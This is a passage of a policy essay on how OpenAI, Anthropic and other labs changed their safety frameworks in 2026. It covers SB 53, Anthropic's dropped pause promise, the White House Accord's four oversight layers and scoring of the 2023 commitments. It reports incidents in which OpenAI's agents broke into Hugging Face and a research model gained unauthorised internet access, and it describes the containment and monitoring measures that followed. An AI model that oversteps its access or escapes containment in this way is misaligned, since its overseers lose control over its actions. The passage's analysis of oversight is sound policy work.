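The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and a careless lab's release raises it to 3 percent. OpenAI then calculates that loosening its own safeguards would raise it to 3.2 percent, and decides that the extra 0.2 points are not meaningful. If other labs reasoned the same way, ten such decisions would add 2 points, as much as the careless release did, even though each decision passed the lab's own test.

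OpenAI announced the clause three months after Trump revoked Biden's order and one month after it had offered the White House voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. The timing is consistent with the view that the promises followed politics. The competition account fits equally well, since the clause is about rivals and does not mention governments. Under the framework, a group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Nobody has published an account of who proposed the clause or whether the policy staff saw it before the announcement, so it is unclear whether lobbyists had a part in it.

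### OpenAI's changes from August to November 2026

The next changes went in the other direction. On August 18, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

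In November OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

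These changes were responses to particular failures, one after another, and they came while the federal government was telling the industry to go faster. Both facts count against a political explanation. On September 29, in the middle of OpenAI's second pause, Trump said he would not support guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The same day, Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

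Legal risk may have mattered too, since any company that expects to be sued over an attack has reason to show that it has tightened its controls. But most of the changes came before California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack.

Jain gave the reason for holding back a product, which is the clearest sign that safety staff had a say in a costly decision. Top executives still had to approve the pauses, and some of them had set aside warnings about monitoring a few months earlier. Lehane's team seems to have followed the safety staff's lead. On September 9, three weeks after the first pause, he called for mandatory national rules and gave AI-accelerated research as the reason. Here the lobbying position moved toward the safety measures, as the extension account predicts, though it took a serious incident to change either.

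### Voluntary promises beside enforceable ones

State laws have changed the legal effect of publishing a safety framework. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so breaking any promise in it can lead to a penalty. A lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise only what it is certain to do, while a safety researcher would want more ambitious commitments.

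Anthropic dealt with this by keeping the RSP voluntary and putting its answer to the law in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

The two documents also cover different dangers. SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and declines to adopt a legal definition. An incident in which a model helped someone kill 60 people would count as catastrophic under the statute, but perhaps not under the policy.

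This separation is defensible. If the RSP were the legal document, Anthropic would have to cut every ambitious goal it might miss, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks safety requires. But the state can enforce only the more cautious text. Eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Because the promise was in the voluntary document, the law did not apply to the decision.

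The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will presumably also check the legal framework, since the law requires that one. Anthropic has promised an outside review of the RSP about once a year, but it will cover only whether the company followed its main procedures.

The law may also have already required some of what Anthropic presented as new. Williams and Freund noted that Risk Reports look broadly consistent with the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires and with the reports expected under the EU's code of practice. The companies would have had to give regulators much of this information anyway, though Risk Reports also made Anthropic's reasoning public. No law required the commitments Anthropic gave up. SB 53 did not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and New York had dropped its ban two months before version 3.0 appeared. Neither lab had publicly backed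 that ban.

That sequence is the closest link in the record between lobbying and a weakened commitment, though the link is indirect. If the labs had campaigned for a legal ban on unsafe releases and won, the law would have held Anthropic's competitors to the same promise, and Anthropic would have lost its main reason for dropping it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

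*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish. The table compares these layers with what the companies had already promised.

| Layer | Content | Nearest earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The labs' safety frameworks, and the 2023 promise to test models for dangerous behavior |
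| Internal checks | A team that confirms the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Anthropic: regular internal reviews, and separate staff to criticize Risk Reports |
| Outside auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Seoul: outside evaluation "as appropriate". OpenAI: audits as often as it chose. Anthropic: yearly check of procedures |
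| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Anthropic: reports to its board and trust. OpenAI: a board committee on safety |

Most of this was familiar to OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest addition was the outside auditor, because the UK government's text of the Seoul commitments left companies to decide when outside evaluation was appropriate. The Accord was a bigger change for the other companies. When METR compared companies' frameworks, it found only intentions to set up internal and external oversight. It also noted that Nvidia's framework concentrated on risks in particular fields, not solely on catastrophe.

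The central idea of a safety framework is a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, and none of the Accord's four layers sets one. A company could adopt all four layers, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous, and still comply by recording the problem and working on it. The Accord neither cancelled nor repeated the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks a company could not sufficiently mitigate.

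The companies' lobbyists do not appear in the published accounts of how the Accord came about. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at the previous week's state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg was sitting next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

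Google and Meta sent their heads of global affairs when companies took their 2023 commitments to Biden, but this time their chief executives came. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

Zuckerberg is a surprising author of the Accord, since Meta had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign even the safety chapter of the EU's code, and he has kept the company apart from calls for a slowdown. The Accord had an obvious appeal for Meta because it contained no penalties and, at first, no timetable, and a voluntary agreement might reduce the pressure for a law. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start that the whole industry could accept, and the text allows that legislators may eventually want to write the measures into law. Still, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,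 described the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures.

Amodei's signature is harder to reconcile with his lobbying. In July, Anthropic had asked for civil penalties and for a government power to block dangerous models. In September he signed a document that contained neither and that Trump called "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Refusing would have left Anthropic outside an agreement that its main competitors had joined, at a time when the administration was hostile to it. But his signature also helped David Sacks present the matter as settled. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

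Two months later, on December 3, officials met the signers and a timetable was set. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the same arrangements on December 6.

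If the companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois can require any. An Illinois auditor will check only whether a lab follows its own framework, while the Accord's auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work, which is more useful to know. But each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord gives no government the power to punish a company that ignores the findings.

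### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The last voluntary agreement with a White House offers some guide to how this one will go. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments by then. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

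OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about it, as a security team might advise, gets no points, while one that publishes a good description of poor work can score well. The low marks on security are therefore weak evidence of poor security, but good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their promise to protect the weights.

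OpenAI's first place also complicates the override account. The company had lobbied against the legal duties in SB 1047 the year before the study appeared, but it still documented its voluntary ones better than its peers did. Despite the high score, within a year of the study employees' warnings about monitoring had gone unheeded and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's compliance with the 2023 text was real, but that text asked for tests and reports, and the failure was in how the company contained its models during testing.

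Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had promised to report publicly on significant new models. Researchers may not be able to do the same for the Accord, under which the internal team and the outside auditor report to a committee of the company's own directors.
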